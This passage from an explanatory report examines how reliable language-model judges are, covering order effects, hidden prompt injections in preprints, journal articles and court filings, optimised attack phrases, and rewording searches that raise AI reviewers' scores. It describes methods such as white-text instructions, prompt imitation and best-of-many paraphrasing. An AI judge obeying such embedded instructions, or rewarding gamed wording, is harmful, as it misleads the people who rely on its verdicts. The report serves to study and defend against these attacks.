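where d is the judge's preference for X over Y and b is its preference for the first position. The 69% and 51% in the example correspond to log-odds of 0.80 and 0.04, which gives d = 0.42 and b = 0.38. Without the position effect, X would win about 60% of the time. That matches the result from counting ties as half a win, but the model can also use pairs that the judge saw in only one order. Its weakness is the assumption that b is the same for every pair, which is doubtful if position matters more when the answers are close.

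### Several answers in a list

A judge can be shown n answers in n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 different orders. Two answers have 2 orders, four have 24 and ten have 3,628,800. Judging every order quickly becomes impractical, so testers have to choose a sample.

In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in March with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each judge read 300 questions, with four answers each, from the factuality part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges and reward models. For each question, it had to pick the most factually reliable answer, and the prompt warned against unsupported detail.

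The judge read each set of answers in seven predetermined orders. In each run, it ranked the answers, scored them from 0 to 100 and noted whether each one expressed appropriate uncertainty. The program then matched the results to the original answers and calculated a combined score for each:

C = 0.50 × average score + 0.25 × rank points + 0.20 × top share + 0.05 × uncertainty share.

All four parts run from 0 to 100. With four answers, first place earns 100 rank points, second 67, third 33 and last 0, and these points are averaged over the seven runs. The top share is how often the answer had the highest score, with credit split between ties. The uncertainty share is how often the judge rated the answer's caution as appropriate.

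| Judge | One order | Seven orders | Gain | Questions improved / worsened |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 89.3% | 5.2 points | 30 / 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.0% | 85.0% | 7.0 points | 39 / 15 |

The method removed about a third of each judge's errors. A sign test on the questions whose outcome changed gives p-values of about 0.023 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0015 for Claude. The counts don't quite match the gains, since 39 improvements and 15 losses would normally give Claude a gain of 8 points, not 7. Partial credit for ties could explain a small discrepancy, but Huang and colleagues say ties were negligible.

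The method takes seven calls per question instead of one, or 2,100 instead of 300 for each judge. Some of the gain may come from repetition. The study has no control in which the judge reads the same order seven times, so it can't separate the effect of changing the order from that of averaging out noise.

Huang and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect majority voting to help. If each run has an independent chance q > ½ of putting the best answer first, a majority vote over K runs fails with probability at most exp(−2K(q − ½)²), which shrinks rapidly as K grows. But they acknowledge that real runs aren't independent. If seven runs were independent and each had an 84% chance of success on every question, the majority vote would fail only about 1.5% of the time. GPT-5.4's actual error rate with seven orders was 10.7%, so most of the remaining mistakes probably recur whatever the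 order.

More elaborate methods did no better during development. Adding a panel to settle disagreements raised accuracy from 79% to only 81% on 50 questions, and letting a separate evidence check override the judge lowered it from 78% to 77%. A pairwise version, tested on 100 JudgeBench pairs for each judge, improved accuracy by 2.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.2 for Claude. It also included an extra judge that solved the problem before comparing the answers, so the gains can't be attributed to order alone.

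### Criteria and score options in a rubric

The order of the scores in a rubric can matter even when there is only one answer to judge. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that choosing a score from a written list is like answering a multiple-choice question. They tested six open models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3 families with a five-point rubric, listing the scores in ten different orders. Each score appeared twice in every position, so a judge with no position bias should choose each position about 20% of the time.

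On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time. An instruction to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

The order of the criteria had a separate effect. When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and relevance, moving a typical criterion changed its average score by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest shift was 0.8 points, for Qwen 3.5 9B. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests. Padolsey also found that clarity scores were about 3.5% lower when clarity came last.

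Xu and colleagues compared averaging scores over ten different orders of the score options with repeating one order ten times, a control that the factuality study lacks. The averaged scores from different orders agreed better with human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons and were never detectably worse. Repetition alone gave only 8% of the gain, but this was at temperature 0, where repeats are nearly identical. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement.

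Switching between the balanced and fixed orders of the score options also changed which of four answers scored highest for 15–41% of prompts. Some of these changes may just be broken ties, since ten nearly identical readings tend to give whole-number scores, which tie more often than the finely spaced averages over different orders. GPT-OSS-120B had very little position bias, yet its top answer still changed for 21–38% of prompts.

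An earlier study, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), recommends listing scores from highest to lowest. Xu and colleagues found that different models favour opposite ends of the list, so this advice should be tested on the specific judge being used.

### Facts within one text

*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) provides the closest test of reordered evidence. Judges that approve or block AI agents' actions changed their decisions much more often when the same evidence was reordered than when the input was identical. This is good evidence that order can affect a judge's verdict, but deciding whether to approve an action is quite different from grading an essay or checking a scientific claim.

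Medical diagnosis gives some idea of how large the effect could be. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), models received patient information bit by bit and could give a diagnosis at any time. Reordering the information changed 29.0–52.9% of final outcomes, depending on the model. Some of these changes may have occurred because some models stopped before seeing all the evidence. But among cases that reached the same point with the same evidence in both orders, 6.2–20.6% still ended in different diagnoses, excluding one small model with only seven such cases.

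*Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that order also mattered in question answering when a model received both correct and contradictory evidence, but no order worked best for every model. Reasoning models were generally less affected, and o3-mini was the most stable.

These results don't give a flip rate for judges reading ordinary reports. To measure one, a tester could take reports with several independent findings, shuffle the findings and compare the verdicts. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, stresses that such a test also needs a noise floor, measured by rerunning the judge on the original order.

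## What happens when the judged text gives the judge instructions?

A language-model judge sometimes follows instructions in the text it is judging. How often this happens depends on the judge, the wording and whether the instruction reaches the model. In one test of two small judges, a plain request changed about 5% of verdicts, and text tuned to the judge changed more than 30%. People have found such instructions in preprints, a journal article and court filings, but none of the cases below includes evidence that an instruction changed a decision.

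### One sequence of tokens

The model usually receives the rubric and the judged text as one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), with no separate input for the judged text.

Chat software marks who wrote each part of the text, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority over sentences in a document. But models learn this priority from examples, so they tend to follow it but may not always do so. Ordinary software can guarantee that data is never treated as instructions. For example, if a programmer declares that a field in a database query contains only data, the database will never run a command typed into that field.

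The judge has to read the submission closely, including any sentences that sound like instructions, and take them into account without acting on them. It can't skip every such sentence, because an essay may quote an order and a safety manual consists mostly of instructions.

An embedded instruction can change a verdict without taking over the judge completely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an instruction multiplies the odds of the requested verdict by four. A judge that had given that verdict a 30% chance would now give it 63%, and one that had given it 5% would now give it 17%. If each judge returns the more likely of two verdicts, only the first changes its answer. The same instruction could therefore flip a borderline case but not a clear one.

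Embedded instructions differ in how they try to influence the judge:

- **Plain requests** ask for a verdict in ordinary language, perhaps with a claim of authority or urgency.
- **Imitations of the prompt** make part of the submission look as if the operator wrote it. For example, the submission may appear to end early, with a new rubric or a finished verdict after it.
- **Optimised phrases** come from an automated search for text that moves a particular judge. They may look like nonsense to a person.

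An author can hide any of these from human readers by using white type, a tiny font or a colour that matches the background. If a program extracts the text from the file before judging, white words produce the same tokens as black ones.

A judge that detects an embedded instruction may also lower the submission's score because of it. If the rubric covers only whether a claim fits its evidence, this too is a failure of invariance. The attempt to cheat may well deserve a penalty, but the operator can impose one separately.

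### What does the author control?

Security researchers distinguish between direct and indirect injection. *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), by the law firm Harris Beach Murtha, describes direct injection as typing a command straight into a chatbot. In indirect injection, the command sits in a document that someone else later gives to the model.

An author who controls only the submission is limited to the indirect kind. They can put text anywhere in the document and repeat it, but they can't edit the rubric or choose the model, and they may not know whether a model will read the document. Someone who controls the judge's prompt, such as a peer reviewer who uploads a manuscript to a chatbot, can rewrite the rubric or ask for a favourable verdict without hiding anything. So experiments that alter the judge's prompt, such as Gupta and colleagues' tests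 of warnings about retraining, don't show what an author could achieve through the submission alone.

The author's knowledge of the judge also matters. An author with a copy of the judge model can try thousands of phrases in private and submit the best one. This author is much more likely to succeed than one who knows nothing about the judge and has to guess, even though both submit only text.

Researchers had already shown in 2024 that such attacks could work on the judges of the time. Raina and colleagues found short universal phrases that raised the scores of many different texts. Shi and colleagues' JudgeDeceiver used optimised text to make a judge prefer a chosen answer in pairwise comparisons. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, a program that gave the same reply to every question won more than 80% of its comparisons on two chatbot leaderboards. The reply answered none of the questions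 but imitated the structure of the judge's prompt.

### Comparing attacks on two small judges

*Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot, 2025) tested several kinds of added text on the same task. The judges were two small open models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Falcon 3 3B. Each judge read a question and two chatbot answers from the MT-Bench comparisons, for which human preferences were available. The researchers added text only to the end of answer B. An attack succeeded if the judge changed its verdict to B.

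| Text added to answer B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Falcon 3 3B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random text of the same length | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Successful optimised text, shuffled | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Plain request or persuasion | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Text optimised for a favourable explanation and verdict | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| JudgeDeceiver | 22.8% | 24.1% |
| Text optimised for the verdict alone | 31.2% | 32.4% |

The first two rows are controls. Random text rarely changed the verdict to B, so the extra length alone can't explain the larger effects. Shuffling the optimised text removed about nine-tenths of the strongest attack's effect, so the order of its tokens mattered far more than which tokens it contained.

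The plain request is the most relevant row for an author who knows nothing about the judge. Its effect is about four percentage points after subtracting the result for random text. The row also mixes instructions with persuasive language, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

The strongest attack searched for text that made the judge more likely to output "B" than "A", which requires access to at least the probabilities behind the verdict. An attacker can get these by downloading an open model, but not when submitting a paper to an unknown reviewer. The attack was about half as effective when it also optimised for a favourable explanation, perhaps because the search then had two goals.

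Several features of the experiment make the exact rates uncertain. Maloyan and colleagues don't report how many comparisons they used or give confidence intervals. They always put the added text in the second answer, B, and didn't swap the order, so position bias could have made the attacks look stronger or weaker. The rates also cover all attempts, so if the judge already preferred B in some comparisons, those verdicts couldn't flip and the effect on the rest was larger than the table shows.

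The two models' results differ by at most 1.5 points in any row, which suggests the findings aren't specific to one developer's model. But both judges are tiny by current standards, and the experiment covers only one task and doesn't test text that imitates the prompt's structure. It is good evidence that tuned text works much better than a plain request on weak judges, but the rates for strong judges could be quite different.

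### Hidden text in a simple quiz

In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested larger models on questions so easy that mistakes should be rare. They made PDF files containing one or two sums, such as 1 + 2, posed as multiple-choice or true/false questions. Some files began with an instruction, in black or white type, to skip the question and give a particular answer. The models had to answer the questions, a different and easier task than grading someone else's answer.

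For the files with one multiple-choice question, the table shows how often each model gave the answer named in the instruction, excluding the case where that answer was correct. Two of the five requested answers were not among the options.

| Model | White instruction followed | Black instruction followed |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
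| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| o3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the well-known models here, followed every instruction. Guo and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, were robust to white text. But DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, also ignored every instruction in white text and followed every one in black. This difference would be hard to explain if both colours had reached the model as the same text. DeepSeek-V3's document reader may have dropped the white text or passed the page on as an image.

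A system can appear to resist hidden instructions when the model has never received them. Guo and colleagues also gave the models screenshots of two of the files, and no model could read the white text. Optical character recognition also works from an image, in which white text on a white background is invisible, although Harris Beach Murtha writes that it picks up text of any colour. Black text is therefore a better test of the model itself, and only o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ignored the black instructions every time on this question.

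They did worse on true/false questions. When the correct answer was "true" and there was a black instruction to answer "false", Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 followed it, while o3 answered correctly. The paper's summary describes DeepSeek-R1 as strong on true/false questions, but the paper's results contradict this.

Each result is a single answer, so noise could account for some of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash got one true/false question wrong with no instruction present. It also lost credit for answering a multiple-choice question with "3", which is the correct sum but not the letter of an option. On two-question files that should have had no instruction, DeepSeek-V3's recorded answers include "Z", which wasn't an option but was the answer requested in the matching attack. An instruction may have carried over from another run, or someone may have recorded the result wrongly. Either way, those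 results can't serve as a clean baseline.

When told to ignore misleading instructions in the file, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 again answered the one-question files correctly, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still followed instructions in black text on the true/false question.

### Hidden prompts in preprints

On 1 July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in preprints, which are papers posted online before formal peer review. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries and were mostly in computer science, according to The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* (2025). heise online's *Give only positive reviews* reports that the authors hid the instructions by using tiny fonts or white type.

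Jones (2026), in *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers*, gives Nikkei's figure as 17 papers, while Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, discusses 18. Lin sorts the instructions into four types, ranging from simple demands for a positive review to detailed frameworks for evaluating the paper.

When the instructions became known, one author planned to withdraw the affected paper, while another defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI without permission.

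Lin rejects this defence because the instructions consistently served the authors' own interests. A demand for praise is also a poor trap. A trap should make the model write something that an honest reviewer would be unlikely to write, such as an unusual phrase. Praise doesn't reveal that a model was used, because some human reviewers will like the paper too, and it gets the author a better review if nobody notices the trap.

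Nobody has shown that these instructions influenced a review. The Guardian noted that the preprints had not yet gone through formal peer review. To show influence on a paper that had been reviewed, an investigator would need to know whether a reviewer used a model, whether the model received the hidden text, and what it would have written without that text. Running the paper through a judge with and without the instruction would show how the instruction affects that judge, but not what the original reviewer did.

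A simulation suggests that instructions hidden in a text can sway the model judging it. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) summarises experiments from the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*, in which hidden instructions raised the quality scores that three AI systems gave to simulated manuscripts. In some conditions, the systems went from never recommending acceptance to nearly always recommending it. They also became worse at identifying scientific flaws. Stricter instructions to the systems didn't reliably prevent these effects. The experiments are more relevant than a quiz about sums, but they used no real confidential manuscripts or human reviewers, and the summary doesn't name the three systems.

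Some reviewers use language models even where the rules forbid it, as the ICML survey showed, so hidden instructions can still reach a model. Official use of AI reviewers may also grow. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. They list vulnerability to manipulation among the known worries about AI reviewers.

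At least one conference has also planted hidden prompts to catch AI-written reviews, and scientists criticised it for doing so, according to a report linked in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for 4 July. Such a trap catches reviewers only if their model follows the hidden text. Each reviewer caught would therefore be evidence that embedded instructions still influence real reviews, but the total would understate the use of AI.

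New guidelines in South Korea ban authors from using hidden prompts, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for 26 September.

### A retracted article and an altered preprint

Two more papers came to light in November 2026. They are easy to confuse because both appear in Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026).

One was an article published in October in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, a Taylor & Francis journal. It contained instructions to write a positive review and avoid criticism. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University in Montreal, drew attention to it on LinkedIn, and the publisher opened an investigation. By 19 November, Taylor & Francis had retracted the article for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation*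 (2026).

Tomorrow's Publisher reports that the authors confirmed inserting the prompt into a revised version of the manuscript. They had put it in the data-availability statement, in white, one-point type. It stayed there through acceptance and production, so anyone who checked the final text missed it. Arsel blamed reviewers who don't read the papers, authors who try to game the system and publishers who automate steps such as copyediting.

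The other paper was a preprint on the repository SSRN. Nick Brown, who investigates problems in published research, found an instruction inside one of its figures, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The instruction was to write a balanced but ultimately favourable review, which would look less suspicious than pure praise. Brown reported the preprint on PubPeer, a site for comments on published research. The journal version doesn't contain the instruction.

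Neither case includes evidence that an AI reviewer read the instruction. The retracted article passed peer review, but so do many articles without hidden prompts. Because the authors added the prompt to a revised version, it can't have influenced reviews of the original submission. The retraction was a response to the attempt, whether or not it worked.

### Hidden instructions in court filings

In the Connecticut case *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed a motion on 24 July 2026 that contained hidden instructions for any AI system reading it. The instructions, in white three-point type, were to agree with the motion and help overturn an earlier ruling against him. The court discovered the text after noticing unusual blank space on the page.

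The court warned the plaintiff on 31 July and called a hearing for 4 August. He hid more text in later filings, this time jokes and a link to a video. On 6 August, Judge Walter Spader Jr. withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically. The plaintiff must now file on paper, but his case can continue.

The instructions didn't affect any ruling because the court doesn't use AI to review filings. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the judge's reasoning that "the wrong lies in the attempt". The judge compared the hidden text to a private message to the court that the other side can't see or answer. He also noted that the plaintiff could have addressed any AI readers openly. He sanctioned the plaintiff for the hidden text and left the merits of the lawsuit for a separate decision. Under the invariance requirement, a language-model judge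 should treat an embedded instruction the same way.

The plaintiff described the text as an audit to find out whether the court was using AI. He told 404 Media (*Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*) that the instruction would either go unread or confirm that a system had processed the document. This explanation has the same weakness as the trap defence for preprints, because a favourable ruling would have helped the plaintiff without revealing whether the judge had used AI.

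Spader found no earlier US decision on the subject and looked to Brazil, where a labour court in Parauapebas had ruled on a similar case on 12 May 2026. The court fined the lawyers, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026). Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, calls the ruling Brazil's first public precedent for punishing lawyers over prompt injection.

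In the Brazilian case, unlike the Connecticut one, an AI system did process the document. Galileu, a tool used by Brazil's labour courts, reportedly detected the hidden instructions in the petition, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1497*. In July, a labour court in Bahia sanctioned another lawyer after Galileu detected a similar attempt, according to OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a technical note for judges in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, also warns about hidden prompts and explains how to identify and punish them.

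### Have judges become more resistant?

Newer models probably resist crude instructions better than GPT-4o did, but the evidence is weak. In Guo and colleagues' quiz, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ignored multiple-choice instructions that GPT-4o always followed. The Brazilian cases also look encouraging, though Galileu may have caught the text with a separate check for hidden type or suspicious phrases. If so, we can't tell from its success whether the underlying model would have followed the instructions.

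Real cases also give a biased picture of how often attacks work. A hidden instruction usually becomes news because a person or program noticed it, so one that made a review or legal summary more favorable without being noticed is much less likely to be reported.

In August 2026, 404 Media gave ChatGPT the Connecticut motion and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when the reporters then asked about prompt injection, said it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. This was one trial, with no comparison to the same motion without the hidden text. The court had denied the plaintiff's earlier request for a default, which may have made denial the easy answer. ChatGPT's account is also weak evidence, because it came only after a leading question and the judges in *The Silent Judge* never mentioned the labels that had changed their verdicts.

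Techdirt reports that when lawyers ran their own informal tests, some models quickly identified the hidden text and pointed it out, while others did not.

None of these is a controlled test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 as a judge. The 2026 checks also used plain requests, which changed only about 5% of verdicts even with Maloyan and colleagues' small models. A strong model that ignores a plain request in white type could still be vulnerable to an imitation of its own prompt or to text optimised against a similar model.

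## Can authors raise scores by searching for better wording?

Authors can raise a judge's score by trying many wordings and keeping the one that scores best. Three studies from 2026 report typical gains of about one to two points on nine- or ten-point scales. These figures overstate the effect of wording alone, because part of the gain may be luck and some of the edits changed the content, though neither problem explains the whole gain.

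Conferences will also find such edits harder to ban than hidden instructions, because anyone can see them and most look like ordinary revision.

### Why is the best of many harder than one at random?

Most tests of rewording use only one or a few new versions of a text, but an author can make as many as they like. Suppose each paraphrase of a paper has a 5% chance of turning a rejection into an acceptance. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 paraphrases succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. Anyone who sees a judge's verdicts may therefore find it easy to beat, even if its flip rate is low.

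Searching for better wording also selects lucky scores. Suppose an author writes 20 paraphrases whose scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points because of wording and 0.4 points because of noise. The combined standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 will be about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, so it appears to gain 1.87 × 0.5 = 0.93 points. Only 0.3²/0.5² = 36% of that gain comes from the wording. The other 64% comes from noise and, on average, disappears when the judge scores the same paraphrase again.

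| Situation | Average gain of a random paraphrase | Winner's gain during the search | Winner's gain when scored afresh |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wording has no effect | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Wording has a small effect | 0 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Same effect, four times as many reviews per version | 0 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

In the first row, the search seems to gain three-quarters of a point even though wording makes no difference. A tester can avoid this mistake by choosing the winner first and then collecting new reviews of both the winner and the original. In the last row, extra reviews make the reported gain smaller but the real gain larger, because the author less often picks a version that scored well by luck. A real search can gain more by starting each new round from the last winner.

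### One rewrite or many?

A single rewrite, with no search, gives a baseline. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had language models rewrite 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, giving the rewriting model each paper and one AI review of it. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, the average score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The reviewers were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of the four prompts told the rewriting model to try to manipulate the reviewer, so the baseline includes more than ordinary editing.

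*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) compared plain paraphrasing with a search for higher-scoring wording. A program paraphrased only the abstract, collected scores from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Claude Sonnet 4, and used them to guide its next attempts, with up to 2,048 reviews per paper. Under ICLR's scoring rules, the original papers averaged 4.2 and plain paraphrases 4.6, while the search reached 5.2 to 6.4, depending on which model wrote the paraphrases and whether it saw the full paper. Three annotators rated both kinds of paraphrase at about 1.7 out of 2 for keeping the original meaning, so the search doesn't seem to have gained its higher scores by changing the meaning more.

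Results from searches and single rewrites aren't directly comparable. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes Baumann and colleagues' 0.45-point effect as similar to a later study's 1.21-point gain, but the larger figure comes from a search that kept only improvements. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) points out that most earlier rewriting studies emphasise successful versions. It keeps every rewrite, including those that lowered the score.

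### Rewording only the abstract

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, report that changing only the abstract significantly raised the scores of about 38% of 80 rejected conference submissions, half written by people and half by AI systems. The abstract makes up about 3.5% of a typical conference paper. The 38% figure excludes the other 20 papers they collected.

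Their program usually tried 20 new abstracts per paper over five rounds, for about $1. It collected six AI reviews of each abstract and kept the best abstract. The final comparison used eight reviews of the original and eight of the winner, so at least some of them must have been done after the search. A paper counted as a success if its average rating rose and a one-sided rank-sum test gave p < 0.05.

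The program ran three separate searches for each paper:

- **Meaning-preserving:** paraphrases of the abstract that should say exactly the same thing.
- **Rewriting:** new abstracts based on a summary of the whole paper.
- **Overclaiming:** versions that make the contribution sound more important.

The 38% counts a paper as a success if any of the three worked. If wording had no effect, three independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one success for about 14% of papers, or about 11 of the 80. The study found roughly 30. The true chance rate is probably a little lower than 14%, because all three tests use the same reviews of the original. So most of the successes are probably not due to chance.

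The looser result, that more than 60% of papers had a higher average rating, is much weaker evidence. If the wording had no effect, the original and the three winners would be equally likely to get the highest average, so at least one winner would beat the original 75% of the time, ignoring ties.

Among the successes, the average gains were 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. If the other papers' scores didn't change on average, the average gains across all 80 papers would be about 0.5 and 0.3 points. These gains are similar to the effect of Baumann and colleagues' single rewrite of the whole paper, although the papers and judges were different.

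Papers that the AI reviewers had clearly rejected were the easiest to improve, with a success rate above 50%, compared with less than 30% for borderline papers. This doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewers are less stable when they reject a paper, because a paper that was unlucky in its first eight reviews will tend to score higher in the next eight even if nobody edits it.

The effect was also weaker on 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, where only the rewriting search was used. Gemini 3 Flash gave significantly higher scores to four of them, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. GPT 5.4 Mini did so for one, the number expected by chance at a 5% significance level. These papers are about twice as long as the conference submissions, so their abstracts may have affected the scores less.

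### Reframing a paper around the same evidence

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, let a program change much more of the paper. It could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, and rephrase descriptions of the method as long as the facts stayed the same. It was not allowed to change the experiments, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results. In each of up to eight rounds, the program read the AI reviews, revised the paper and kept the new version if the reviews improved.

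The study drew on more than 500 recent preprints. Success meant a gain of at least one point on a ten-point scale.

| Judge | Original score | Final score | Gained at least one point |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

The average gain across the three judges was 1.21 points, and the average success rate was 75.1%. Unlike the figures for abstracts, the average gain includes papers whose scores didn't improve.

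The researchers don't describe scoring the winning versions again, so some of the gain could be luck, but only a small part. Each version got three reviews, and the standard deviation between reviews of the same paper averaged 0.10 to 0.28 points, depending on the judge. With the noisiest judge, picking the best of eight equally good versions would add about 1.42 × 0.28/√3 = 0.23 points. Some papers may have had noisier scores than average, but the noise would have to be several times larger to produce gains of this size.

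A comparison on a subset of the papers suggests that both the search and the freedom to edit the whole paper mattered.

| Method | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One rewrite of the whole paper | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Search over abstracts | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Repeated revision with a fixed set of edits | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Full search | 1.53 | 1.02 |

The search over abstracts did little better than a single rewrite here, but it tried only 24 abstracts per paper, about a tenth as many as Kaneko's program did.

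The revisions often changed the papers' claims, which is the bigger problem with the 75.1%. Three annotators compared 30 pairs of original and revised papers without knowing which was which, and only 20 pairs met the study's standard for having the same scientific content. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means unchanged, the experimental setup scored 1.93 and the method 1.87, but the conclusions and main claims scored only 0.97. The program could also delete authors' admissions that their experiments were insufficient, and reviewers should have that information.

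Yang, Sha and colleagues conclude that the scientific content stayed the same. Their audit supports this fairly well for the methods and experiments, but not for the claims. The study therefore shows that authors can gain a point or more without new experiments, but it doesn't measure the effect of presentation alone.

### Stylistic edits to chatbot answers

*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) tested a search program called BITE on chatbot answers. BITE has eight types of edit, such as adding an emoji, changing the layout or lengthening the answer. It gets 25 attempts per answer and uses the judge's scores to learn which edit to try next. The judges were o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B.

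The researchers report a success rate above 65% and gains of one to two points on a nine-point scale. They count any increase in score as a success, which is a weak standard when a program gets 25 attempts. But success rates are still high in a more detailed analysis from the same study, which requires an individual score to rise by at least one point or a pairwise verdict to change in the edited answer's favour. The table shows the results for questions with factual answers, where style should matter least.

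| Method | Attempts | Scores, AlpacaEval | Scores, Arena-Hard | Pairwise, AlpacaEval | Pairwise, Arena-Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One general rewrite | 1 | 64.1% | 70.2% | 32.7% | 54.0% |
| Repeated general rewrites | 25 | 78.3% | 86.5% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Edits chosen at random | 25 | 94.8% | 91.2% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| BITE | 25 | 96.0% | 95.8% | 69.5% | 76.9% |

Choosing edits at random worked nearly as well as BITE's learned choices. Most of the gain seems to come from trying varied edits and keeping the best result, which anyone can do without a sophisticated program. Luck alone is unlikely to explain BITE's success, because it beat repeated general rewrites in every column, and those also got 25 tries.

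The number of attempts also affects the comparison with prompt injection. BITE raised all five judges' scores more than embedded instructions did, but each embedded instruction was tried only once.

Several of the edits change the content. One adds an invented book citation, another claims that most previous evaluators gave the answer full marks, and a third adds an irrelevant fact. GPT-5 rated how well each type of edit kept the original meaning on a scale from −1 to 1. The invented citation scored 0.72 and the false claim about previous evaluators scored 0.94, so these ratings reveal little about whether an edit kept the meaning. The success rates aren't broken down by type of edit, so it isn't clear how much the harmless edits achieved. Much of the gain disappeared when another model removed stylistic features before judging, although this step may also have removed some of the false additions.

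### Does a clearer paper deserve a higher score?

A higher score after rewording may be justified. Conferences ask reviewers to judge clarity, and *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* accepts that some sensitivity to presentation is therefore appropriate. A clearer explanation may also help a reviewer see that a method is sound, in which case the original score was too low.

Baumann and colleagues reply that their rewrites added no experiments and had no human oversight. Many of the edits changed hedges or words of emphasis, such as "robust". Some of the more substantial edits added interpretations that the results didn't support. This is a good reason to distrust automated rewriting, but the clearer parts of a rewrite may still have deserved credit.

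In a study by Li, Zhang and colleagues, AI reviewers scored soundness, contribution and presentation separately. Reworded abstracts raised the soundness and contribution scores more than the presentation score, which should have risen most if the abstracts were merely clearer. In one case, an abstract that was supposed to have exactly the same meaning raised a paper's overall rating from 3 to 6, along with its soundness and contribution scores, even though the experiments were unchanged.

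This shows that new wording can raise scores well beyond the one for writing. It doesn't quite prove that the extra points were undeserved, because the soundness rubric includes whether the evidence supports the central claims. An abstract that states those claims more carefully could deserve a higher soundness score without new evidence. Overclaiming also raised ratings, and those gains are harder to defend because exaggerated claims should fit the evidence less well.

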